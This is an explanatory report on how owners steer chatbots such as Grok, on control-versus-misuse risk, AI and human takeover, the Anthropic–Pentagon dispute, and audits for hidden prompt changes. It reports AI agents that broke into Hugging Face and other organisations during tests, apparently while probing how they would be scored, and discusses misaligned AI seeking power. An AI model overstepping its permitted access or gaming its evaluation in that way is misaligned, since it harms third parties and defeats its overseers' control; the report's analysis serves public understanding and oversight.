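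But the formula also adds 0.067, so a politician with a voting score of exactly zero still moves right, and Democrats move left less than equally extreme Republicans move right. This is consistent with a general shift to the right as well as a stretch towards both extremes, but it is only modest evidence because the middle of a voting scale isn't necessarily the political centre.

To test for Musk's influence, the researchers looked at 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000. Their biographies had moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races where it had not spent money. The difference could easily be chance. xAI is therefore unlikely to have favoured Musk's candidates much over other Republicans, but the comparison does not test whether his politics shaped Grokipedia as a whole, because slanting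 every biography towards his opinions would have moved both groups equally.

The program also can't reliably tell an author who supports a politician from one who describes the politician's opinions at length. Nobody has checked whether other companies' models would stretch the spectrum the same way. If they did, the stretch would probably have nothing to do with Musk.

A broader study, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), found a pattern closer to Musk's politics. It compared articles on 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world. Four AI models rated each article's bias for or against its subject on a scale from −2 to +2. They rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased, mostly in the subject's favour.

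The researchers then compared the ratings with experts' scores of the politicians' parties. On Grokipedia, the average rating was 0.22 higher for politicians whose parties were one standard deviation further to the economic right, while on Wikipedia there was no clear effect. Party support for LGBT equality lowered the rating by about 0.10 on Grokipedia and raised it by about 0.08 on Wikipedia. These differences are small on a five-point scale, but ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings, compared with 6% in Wikipedia's.

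All four AI judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, though Grok's ratings differed only slightly. Their agreement matters more here than their differences in strictness, which were large. Claude rated 25% of all the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. Nobody has compared the judges' ratings with human ones. Vlahos and colleagues leave open whether the difference between the encyclopedias came from Grok's training or from the instructions xAI used to generate the articles.

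### The praise for Musk in November 2025

When Grok ranked Musk above Jesus as a role model and above Mike Tyson as a boxer, Musk said users had tricked it. He could be partly right, since asking who would win a fight between Musk and Tyson encourages a joking answer. One could test his explanation by putting the same questions to the same version of Grok with another billionaire's name. If Grok also ranked Jeff Bezos above Tyson, the users' wording would probably be the cause, but if it did this only for Musk, the cause must be something in its training, instructions or sources.

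If Grok flatters Musk, a deliberate order is only one possible explanation. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions in July were apparently unintended. A report by the news agency AFP, carried by SpaceDaily, describes Grok's response to a question about the New York mayoral election. Grok found no recent posts by Musk about the race, but noted that one candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision." AFP found that Grok did not mention Musk in most answers. A model that sometimes treats its owner as an authority might also overpraise him when a user encourages it to.

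The episode is poor evidence of a political shift, because a chatbot can rate Musk the world's best boxer and still give answers about taxes that contradict his views. Promptfoo found earlier in 2025 that Grok was harsher about Musk's companies than the other models it tested.

### How much of the movement xAI caused

xAI's deliberate changes probably caused most of the rightward movement that the *Times* found in the summer of 2025. The reporters recreated older versions of Grok by changing its prompt, and the version without xAI's public prompt was more neutral. xAI also never disowned the lines it added in July. The leftward movement on social issues was more likely a side effect.

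By June 2026, the prompt on X couldn't fully explain Grok's answers, because Grok still gave ten right-only answers when Schaul supplied his own instructions, which contained no politics. Training text that Grok shares with its rivals can't explain why it differed from them, but fine-tuning could, especially since xAI had told the people who rate Grok's answers to look for "woke ideology." Training on posts from X could also have contributed, as could hidden input like the 1,240 tokens Parikh noticed.

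Ordinary training seems to pull Grok to the left. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, used four methods and found that most chatbots leaned left at the beginning of 2025. If Grok without steering would have answered Schaul's questions as Claude or GPT-5.5 did, its score of −7 means that steering moved it 36 to 70 points to the right. But Gemini also scored −7, and Google presumably wasn't trying to make it conservative. Grok's one-sided conservative answers are therefore better evidence of steering than its average score.

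It is much harder to say how much of the 92% in Convovo's study comes from steering. The immediate cause was the material Grok found online. If xAI chose or ranked those sources for their politics, nearly all of the 92% could be owner steering. If Grok read conservative guides because xAI had built a search tool around X for commercial reasons, very little of it was. Some of the difference between Grokipedia and Wikipedia probably comes from the way a language model writes about politicians, and the rest could come from xAI's instructions or the model's own political lean.

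Musk's company has therefore succeeded on some subjects, such as fertility and probably trans rights, where Grok's new answers closely match his opinions. Its success across politics in general is much less certain. After more than a year of complaints and changes, Grok still gave only the left's side in 12 of Schaul's 30 answers, and without a web search it recommended no Republicans.

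## Whether better control of AI makes people safer

If xAI had been able to steer Grok precisely in July 2025, Grok would not have praised Hitler, but it might have flattered Musk too subtly for most users to notice. People who worry mainly about misalignment want developers to have precise control so that AI does what its developers intend, while people who worry mainly about owners fear some developers' intentions.

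Fears of misalignment and of misuse can both be justified. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider a future AI that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work. If it pursued aims its designers didn't want, it might overpower humanity. If it reliably did what they wanted, they could use it to overpower everybody else. They couldn't do that with an unreliable AI, because it wouldn't stick to a long plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current techniques for making AI behave as intended plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they admit this is speculative.

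One argument for expecting a misaligned AI to seek power is that power helps with almost any aim. A critic could reply that most aims call for something more specific than power, just as people who want to stay alive should above all drink water. Defenders of the argument answer that people who drink water also look after their health in other ways, and a capable AI that pursues its aim directly could also gather power.

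### Precise or crude, few or many

How dangerous precise control is depends on who has it. Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek fit roughly into a table like this:

| | Few people have control | Many people have control |
|---|---|---|
| Control is crude | Grok and Gemini. One company's mistake reaches all its users at once. | Downloaded copies of DeepSeek's R1. Many people make their own mistakes, and nobody can recall the copies. |
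| Control is precise | DeepSeek's own chatbot comes closest. The few can use AI against everyone else. | None of the three. One malicious person among many gets reliable help with something like a biological weapon. |

Grok and Gemini both belong on the left because neither company gave users any say, although Musk personally demanded many of Grok's changes and several teams at Google probably had a part in Gemini's pictures. DeepSeek's own chatbot is only just in the lower row, since it still responds to many sensitive questions.

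DeepSeek appears twice because it published R1's weights. The Chinese government can make the company change its own chatbot, but it couldn't stop Perplexity from retraining a copy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that publishing the weights of very powerful models would let more people misuse them and make it harder to ensure that everyone ran them safely. They think it would also let independent researchers study the models, and that power would be less concentrated than if only a few groups had the best AI.

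### An example with invented numbers

Let *m* be the chance that a powerful AI causes a disaster nobody intended. Let *q* be the chance that whoever controls it tries to seize power with it, and *s* the chance that the attempt succeeds. If only one of the two disasters can happen, the total risk is

*m* + *q* × *s*.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose better training cuts *m* from 10% to 4%. It also raises *s* from 10% to 60%, because a plotter's AI now does what he tells it to. An unchecked owner has a 20% chance of trying, while one who has to get past a board, auditors and rivals has a 5% chance.

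| | Crude control | Precise control |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked owner | 10% + 2% = 12% | 4% + 12% = 16% |
| Checked owner | 10% + 0.5% = 10.5% | 4% + 3% = 7% |

The same improvement in training makes people less safe under the unchecked owner and safer under the checked one. With these figures, the gain equals the loss when 6% = *q* × 50%, so better control is worth having as long as *q* is below 12%.

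Nobody knows the real figures, and *q* probably isn't fixed. If doubts about an AI's loyalty deter plotters, as Filan argued, more precise control could encourage them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also warn that a partial improvement could give an owner enough control for one catastrophic act while leaving the AI nearly as likely to pursue aims of its own. In the formula, *s* would rise and *m* would hardly fall.

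### AI takeover and human takeover

Adding the two risks together treats the two disasters as equally bad. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a takeover by a person using AI would be worse than a takeover by AI. He calls the piece a rough note and published it to get comments.

Davidson's argument starts with how people and AI systems get their values. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, and selfish behaviour still benefits them in many ordinary situations. Developers reward AI for being helpful and honest, and they can watch it far more closely than anyone can watch a person. He finds current models nicer and more patient than most people.

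But the average person and the average AI don't seize power. Suppose we score values from −10 to 10, again with invented numbers. Nine people in ten score 1 and the tenth scores −3, while nine AI systems in ten score 5 and the tenth scores −10. The average AI (3.5) is much better than the average person (0.6). If only those with negative scores would seize power, though, the AI that does so (−10) is far worse than the person (−3). Davidson accepts that this makes AI takeover look worse, because we know much less about how bad an AI's values could be than we do about a person's.

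He then weakens the point. Whether an AI seizes power may depend mostly on whether it accepts limits on its actions, and only partly on how good its goals are. Its developers could have failed to teach it to accept limits but still taught it to care about people. A human who seizes power is likely to be ruthless and self-obsessed, and may want revenge or enjoy cruelty. But a ruler who already has everything has less reason to hurt anyone.

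Davidson also considers it "a very big deal" that a human ruler could make enormous mistakes a far more intelligent AI would avoid, though a ruler who took the AI's advice might avoid them too.

The argument is weakest in moving from today's friendly chatbots to future systems, as Davidson partly acknowledges. Future AI may learn mainly by completing tasks in automated environments, where training rewards progress and efficiency much more than kindness. Such AI could fill the future with activity that has almost no value to people. Emergent misalignment also gives reason for doubt, because a little bad training can make a friendly model hostile. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that people there had discussed the question earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

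The comparison between a human takeover and an AI takeover is too uncertain to justify neglecting either danger. Davidson thinks so few people work on preventing AI-enabled coups that the work would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover.

### Safeguards against both

Some precautions help whichever danger is greater. The audits that Forethought proposes for finding hidden loyalties might also find aims that nobody deliberately gave the model, and monitoring the model's behavior could reveal either.

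Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "uniform improvements" for measures that lower one risk without raising the other. They suggest slowing the race between companies, having outsiders assess powerful models before release, making companies liable for harm, and requiring them to know who their customers are. Because none of these measures gives an owner finer control over what his AI does, they could lower *m* in the formula without raising *s*. Some would also lower *q*.

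Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour technical research on robustness, which means an AI behaves the same way when it gets strange or hostile requests. Robustness would have helped with Grok in July 2025. But they note that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system, so a company that had given it the wrong aims could not change them.

### The obedience dilemma

Suppose an AI runs a country's electricity grid and is ordered to cut off a city. The AI should refuse if the order comes from a president who wants to punish protesters there, but obey at once if it comes from engineers who have noticed that the AI is about to overload the lines. An AI that always obeys will help the president punish the city. Letting it refuse orders it judges harmful would prevent that, but it may then also refuse the engineers, because an AI that is wrong about the lines will probably misjudge their order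 as harmful too.

Safety researchers call an AI corrigible if people can correct it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that whoever can correct an AI can also put it to a new purpose, including a terrible one. They distinguish an AI that keeps the aims its owner had at the time of training from one that adopts the owner's new aims as they change. An AI that kept its original aims would be much less useful to an owner who turned tyrant, but also to an honest company that discovered a mistake in those aims.

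One compromise is an AI that may refuse a task but never resists when its owner switches it off or retrains it. The engineers could then shut down the grid's AI even if it disagreed. The president could also shut it down, or have it retrained until it stopped refusing. Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals cheaply, so this arrangement restrains an ordinary user much better than an owner. It may still delay an owner, since retraining takes time and usually staff, one of whom might object.

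Forethought recommends another compromise, a law-abiding AI. Apart from Filan's worry about strictness, a leader can change the law. Davidson told AXRP that heads of state who seize power gradually tend to fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists, then pass real laws that give themselves more power. His main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. A law-abiding AI could have helped draft all of those laws. Davidson suggests having machines predict what honest judges would decide, which helps somewhat, but only if the people who train the machines want an honest prediction.

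The AI Futures Project's forecasters propose that companies publish their AI's rules. People could then object to the rules but couldn't make the owner change them. xAI, for example, let Grok 4 be politically incorrect despite the July scandal. Rules can also conflict, as when a model has to be both helpful and harmless. Users who want to misuse a model often exploit such conflicts.

A more ambitious idea is to train AI to serve everyone's interests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this resolves the dilemma in principle. In practice, somebody has to decide what those interests are, and anyone who obtains the model's weights can retrain it to serve only themselves.

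### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision.) About 700 agents took part. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published reports on the attack in August. OpenAI did not find out that its agents were probably responsible until about a week after the attack ended, and it later paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

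Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the break-in, so asking whose interests the agents served does little to explain it. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. Davidson feared similar behavior from AI trained with automated rewards for completing tasks, though these agents were not trying to take over more than the test required.

Both companies could still stop their models, so they had not fully lost control. But OpenAI could not stop an attack it didn't know its agents were making. Incidents like these suggest that people still need to ask whether they can control AI, as well as who controls it.

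### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also made the question of who controls AI more serious. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for these agencies allowed more than Anthropic's commercial terms, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

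In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. His second argument is an objection to law-following AI in general, because an AI may be able to do something harmful before any legislature has thought to forbid it.

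On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he said, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also said he might use an emergency law to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge observed that this would have meant treating the company as essential to national security instead of as a threat to it.

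Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Pentagon issued designations against Anthropic under two laws, and that Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and cancelled one designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it.

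Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, in the appeals court's reasoning, the Pentagon needed only a reasonable concern about risk, not proof of bad intent. Its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The California judge had given the refusals little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the appeals court also took into account Anthropic's ability to train and update the model, which every company that builds such a model has.

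The two judges in the majority doubted that anyone fully controls Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box." That doubt supports both the Pentagon's wish not to depend on Claude and Anthropic's view that Claude shouldn't run weapons by itself.

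The best argument for the Pentagon is about accountability. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a conservative think tank that backed the government in court, says a company may turn down military work but can't expect "a private veto over lawful operations" once its product is part of military systems. Nobody elected Amodei, and people who dislike Musk deciding what Grok says should also be uneasy about any executive deciding what an army may do.

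But "veto" overstates Anthropic's power. The restrictions were only contract terms, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon could also turn to other companies, and by May it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six others in its classified systems. Seventeen former national security officials, quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, argue that the ruling discourages all AI companies from adding safeguards, since any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could get them blacklisted.

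OpenAI has stayed on better terms with the Pentagon while claiming similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company says its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI also says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone." If OpenAI describes its contracts accurately, the Pentagon can accept such limits from some suppliers, though the wording may differ in important ways.

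On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

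Two days after the government's filing, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks and a CNBC report that the military had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's technology. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened its cybersecurity model, Mythos 5.2, to approved security teams in the US public sector.

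## What published prompts, audits and laws can reveal

Someone who suspects a company of slanting its chatbot usually has only its answers to go on, whereas Anthropic and the Pentagon could both read the contract terms they were fighting over. A conservative answer about taxes might come from the training text, fine-tuning, the system prompt, the search results or chance, and the answer alone wouldn't show which. Companies, researchers and governments have tried several ways to let outsiders see more, but each reveals only some of these causes.

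### xAI's prompt repository

xAI has published system prompts for Grok on GitHub since May 2025. Anthropic had started doing this for its Claude apps in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta published none for their leading models, according to the November edition of Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety.

GitHub keeps a dated history of every edit a company uploads, so outsiders can compare the edits with changes in the chatbot's answers. The Decoder gives an example from the *New York Times* analysis. On 8 July 2025, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders. After xAI told it on 11 July not to trust the mainstream media blindly, Grok called the idea of infinite genders "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

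The published text can also settle disagreements in the press. One news report suggested that xAI withdrew Grok 4's permission to be politically incorrect on 15 July, while The Decoder reported that the company restored it that day. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reproduces a Grok 4 prompt from GitHub that contains both the permission and the warning about outside sources that xAI added that week. So xAI either kept the permission or soon restored it.

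The repository has never been a complete record, though. In July 2025, Willison pointed out that xAI updated it by hand and urged the company to publish every new prompt there automatically. A month later, Grok's website accidentally exposed the prompts for several Grok characters. TechRider's *Prompturile expuse ale Grok scot la suprafață latura conspiraționistă și extremă*, a Romanian report, describes one of them, a "crazy conspiracist" who spends time on the forum 4chan and thinks a secret group controls the world. The leak suggests that users could not previously read these instructions, although directing Grok to play a character is different from steering its ordinary answers.

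The repository has also fallen out of date. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the project, showed that the repository had last changed six months earlier. xAI had begun releasing Grok 4.20 in February, and a new model's prompt would presumably differ at least in the model's name. So anyone who checked the repository that spring to learn why Grok 4.20 was so "BASED" was probably reading an older model's instructions. The repository was still public in about September 2026, when xAI listed it among its projects.

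Convovo found a different gap in October 2026, when it detected about 1,240 hidden tokens in Grok's input. An API normally reports how many tokens it processed, so a customer who sends 40 and sees a count of 1,280 can tell that something was added but not what it says. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, the extra tokens were in every request and the researchers could not remove them. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports them in only "some" requests.

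The 1,240 tokens may be harmless. The Future of Life Institute's index records that xAI's repository included text the company puts in front of API requests, and the tokens could be a later version of that text. But they amount to roughly 900 words, which is enough room for an instruction like the February 2025 one about Musk and Trump, which took up one line.

Even a complete and current prompt would show only part of what shapes a chatbot's answers. The published Grok 4 prompt tells the model to look for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders," but the search tool determines which pages come back. In Convovo's small follow-up test, Grok's preference for Republicans disappeared when the researchers switched search off, which nobody could have predicted from that instruction. The prompt also doesn't show what xAI rewarded in fine-tuning or who asked for a particular sentence.

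### Published rules of behaviour

Some companies also publish the rules they want their models to follow, which apply to training as well as prompts. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ChatGPT must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under it, Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when advising people, and should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

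Published rules give critics a definite standard to hold a company to. If Claude began recommending Anthropic's products over better ones, the recommendations would plainly breach Anthropic's published rules. Without those rules, the company could answer that every adviser has preferences.

If Claude breached its constitution, it would still be unclear whether Anthropic had secretly ordered the breach or had failed to train Claude properly. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so an owner caught steering could call it an ordinary fault. Published rules may also not cover every model. Anthropic's constitution is for its general-access models, and the company says it trains some specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution.

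*AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) collected the companies' rules on election questions shortly before the midterms. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, OpenAI wants its models to avoid political bias, and Google wants its tools to offer a range of perspectives. Prem and Kshirsagar did not test whether the models comply. Their entry for xAI includes X's labels on certain election posts, which are a rule for the social network and not for a chatbot. In June, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) had reported finding no public statement about generative AI in that year's elections from any major platform other than these three. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on Grok's prompts and Musk's posts to learn how xAI intends the chatbot to handle politics.

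### A statistical test for changed answers

An outside audit doesn't depend on what the company chooses to publish. Kröger and Barkett propose one that needs only the chatbot's answers. They adapted it from a test Levin and colleagues designed to detect whether someone was using another company's system prompt without permission.

Statistics are necessary because a chatbot words its answers differently each time, and a slanted answer can look reasonable. In one of the paper's examples, a model with a neutral prompt answers a question about abortion by listing points of agreement and dispute. With a conservative Christian prompt that tells it not to mention its faith, the model writes about protecting "the most vulnerable" and supporting mothers. A reader who saw only the second answer might not suspect a hidden instruction.

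The audit works like this:

1. The auditor writes a few open questions on a sensitive topic. Kröger and Barkett used five for each experiment and had GPT-4o write them.
2. The auditor asks each question *k* times, and later asks it *k* times again. This gives two batches of answers.
3. A separate program turns every answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Similar texts get similar lists.
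4. The auditor averages the embeddings in each batch, which gives two averages, *μ*₁ and *μ*₂, and calculates their cosine similarity, *s* = (*μ*₁ · *μ*₂) / (‖*μ*₁‖ ‖*μ*₂‖). It is 1 if the averages point in exactly the same direction, and lower the further apart they point.
5. For each question, the auditor mixes the old and new answers together, deals them at random into two new batches, and calculates the similarity again. The auditor repeats this many times.
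6. The *p*-value is the share of these random deals in which the similarity is as low as the real one or lower. If it is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

Suppose the similarity between Monday's answers and Friday's is 0.97. If 400 of 1,000 random regroupings of the answers give 0.97 or less, *p* = 0.4 and the difference is no larger than the chatbot's usual variation. If only 3 do, *p* = 0.003, which is strong evidence that the answers differ between the two days. Shuffling the answers separately for each question ensures that the test compares answers about school prayer only with other answers about school prayer.

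Kröger and Barkett tried this on prompts they had altered themselves, along with pairs they had left unchanged:

| What they added to the prompt | Model | Changes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A religious outlook | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| A religious outlook | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory or sympathy with a political controversy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
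| The same | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| A conservative Christian outlook | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The second experiment is the most impressive, because the prompts told the models to hide their beliefs and the questions were about general politics. For example, a model with a hidden belief in the Pizzagate conspiracy theory answered questions about inequality and education.

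For the Grok 4 experiment, Kröger and Barkett used xAI's real prompt, which is much longer than the others. But they wrote only one altered version, so all 37 successes are detections of the same change. The change was also fairly conspicuous, because it mentioned "biblical values" and limited government in several places, and one of the five questions was about prayer in schools. They wanted to test the prompt that made Grok talk about South Africa, but xAI never published it.

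### What the test can miss

The test compares a chatbot with its own past, so it can't detect a slant that was there from the start. Kröger and Barkett's "neutral" version of Grok 4 used xAI's published prompt, which already told the model to assume that the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The audit would not flag those instructions if xAI never changed them.

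A positive result also doesn't show that the change was political. Levin and colleagues found that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt could produce a detectable difference, and a routine model update probably would too. Someone still has to read the answers to judge which way they have moved. The audit doesn't reveal who made the change or why.

Repeating the test creates more false alarms. An auditor who checks one topic every day with a threshold of 0.05 should expect about 18 a year even if nothing changes (365 × 0.05). A stricter threshold would prevent most of these but miss more small changes. Checking less often makes it easier to miss brief changes. Grok's faulty update of July 2025 lasted 16 hours, and an auditor who tested it once a week, at a time unrelated to the update, would have had about a one in ten chance of catching it.

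Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to the system prompt. A change in fine-tuning or search could also alter the answers enough to trigger the alarm, but nobody could tell from the alarm which layer had changed.

An auditor could check whether the Grok app uses the prompt xAI published on GitHub by running Grok with that prompt and comparing its answers with the app's. The comparison would be fair only if the model, the search tool and any hidden additions were the same in both. A difference would not prove that xAI had lied, but it would be a good reason to ask the company for an explanation.

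### Auditing the product people use

Most audits use an API because researchers can send thousands of questions through it automatically. Companies often object that the API differs from the product. OpenAI raised this objection to Convovo's study, and Anthropic raised it after researchers for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, found that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three questions about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared the API with the website and got similar results.

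CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how the Princeton audit questioned ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 users. A browser extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Comparing the two answers without memory showed how much ChatGPT's answers vary anyway, so the researchers could tell whether memory made a further difference.

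The answers moved slightly towards each user's own party, by roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point partisan scale. There is no sign that OpenAI intended this. But an auditor who used only new accounts would have missed the shift, and would also miss an owner who slanted answers only for certain people.

When the researchers repeated the experiment a week after the election, they found a much larger change in another layer, the sources ChatGPT cited. Before the vote, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplied OpenAI with official voting information. Afterwards none did, according to CITP Blog. The change was probably innocent, since the election was over, but it shows that repeating an audit can reveal a change in sources that nobody would find in a system prompt.

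Grok has had less of this attention, but ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) included the consumer version of Grok 4.3 in its September 2026 test of six companies' chatbots. The test used 15 ordinary questions and five deliberately difficult ones for each state, and examined accuracy and choice of sources at one point in time.

Detecting later steering requires a record of earlier answers. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that the researchers built such a record for the 2024 election and found that the traits chatbots associated with the candidates shifted over time. In late 2026, such audits still depended on researchers choosing to run them, and the companies did not have to cooperate.

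### The US order on "woke AI"

A government can demand documents that researchers can't get. On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok praised Hitler, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." The order names neither Grok nor Gemini, but its first example is plainly Gemini. It describes an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings because its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy.

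It applies to language models that federal agencies buy, which must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where possible.

Google's hidden rewriting of image requests and the February 2025 instruction that shielded Musk and Trump would both have broken this rule. The lines xAI added that July are harder to judge. They were partisan, but xAI had published them, so it could argue that any user could see them. The word "intentionally" excludes accidents and slants from training that nobody chose, and outsiders seldom have evidence of intent.

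The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, agencies must obtain a company's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and what it was tested for, instructions for users, and a way to report bad answers. They can also ask for more, including information about training, system prompts and tests for bias. These documents could expose more layers than xAI's repository does, but they go to the agency, and the public may never see them.

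Critics object that a neutrality rule is itself a form of state steering. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a "dogma" and lists related concepts such as systemic racism. An official who decides which beliefs count as dogma can reward companies whose chatbots avoid them. China's rules are far harsher, since they cover every public chatbot and can be used to shut one down, but American companies also have a reason to please the government. Bernard observed in June 2026 that they were already defending themselves against accusations of anti-conservative bias.

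Supporters can reply that the government is only a customer here. It has to choose some model and has good reason to want an accurate one, and companies can still sell whatever they like to everyone else. This reply is convincing if disclosure is enough to comply, because a company could then keep its slant and describe it, but much less convincing if officials start judging the answers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also shows how much pressure the government can apply as a customer. A rule that required the same disclosures without naming a disfavoured ideology would reveal just as much and be harder to use for steering.

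TechRider reports that a plan to offer Grok to federal agencies collapsed after the "MechaHitler" episode, but by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from companies including xAI in classified systems.

### Grok's sexualised images

In early 2026, regulators acted against Grok without having to find out who had steered it. Around the new year, X users had Grok edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. A few days later, California's attorney general told xAI to stop, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings before the end of the month. xAI said it had blocked such requests, but easy workarounds remained, according to Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch*.

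Users had asked for these pictures. Regulators examined whether the companies had assessed the risk and done enough to prevent the harm, as they might with any other dangerous product. Nobody needed to show that Musk wanted the pictures, which matters because neither a published prompt nor an audit can establish intent.

It works because the harm is visible in the picture and often illegal. A slanted answer about taxes is usually legal, and in the United States the Constitution may protect it. To make companies liable for political answers in the same way, a government would first have to decide which answers were wrong. China's rules already hold companies liable by treating them as the producers of whatever their chatbots write.
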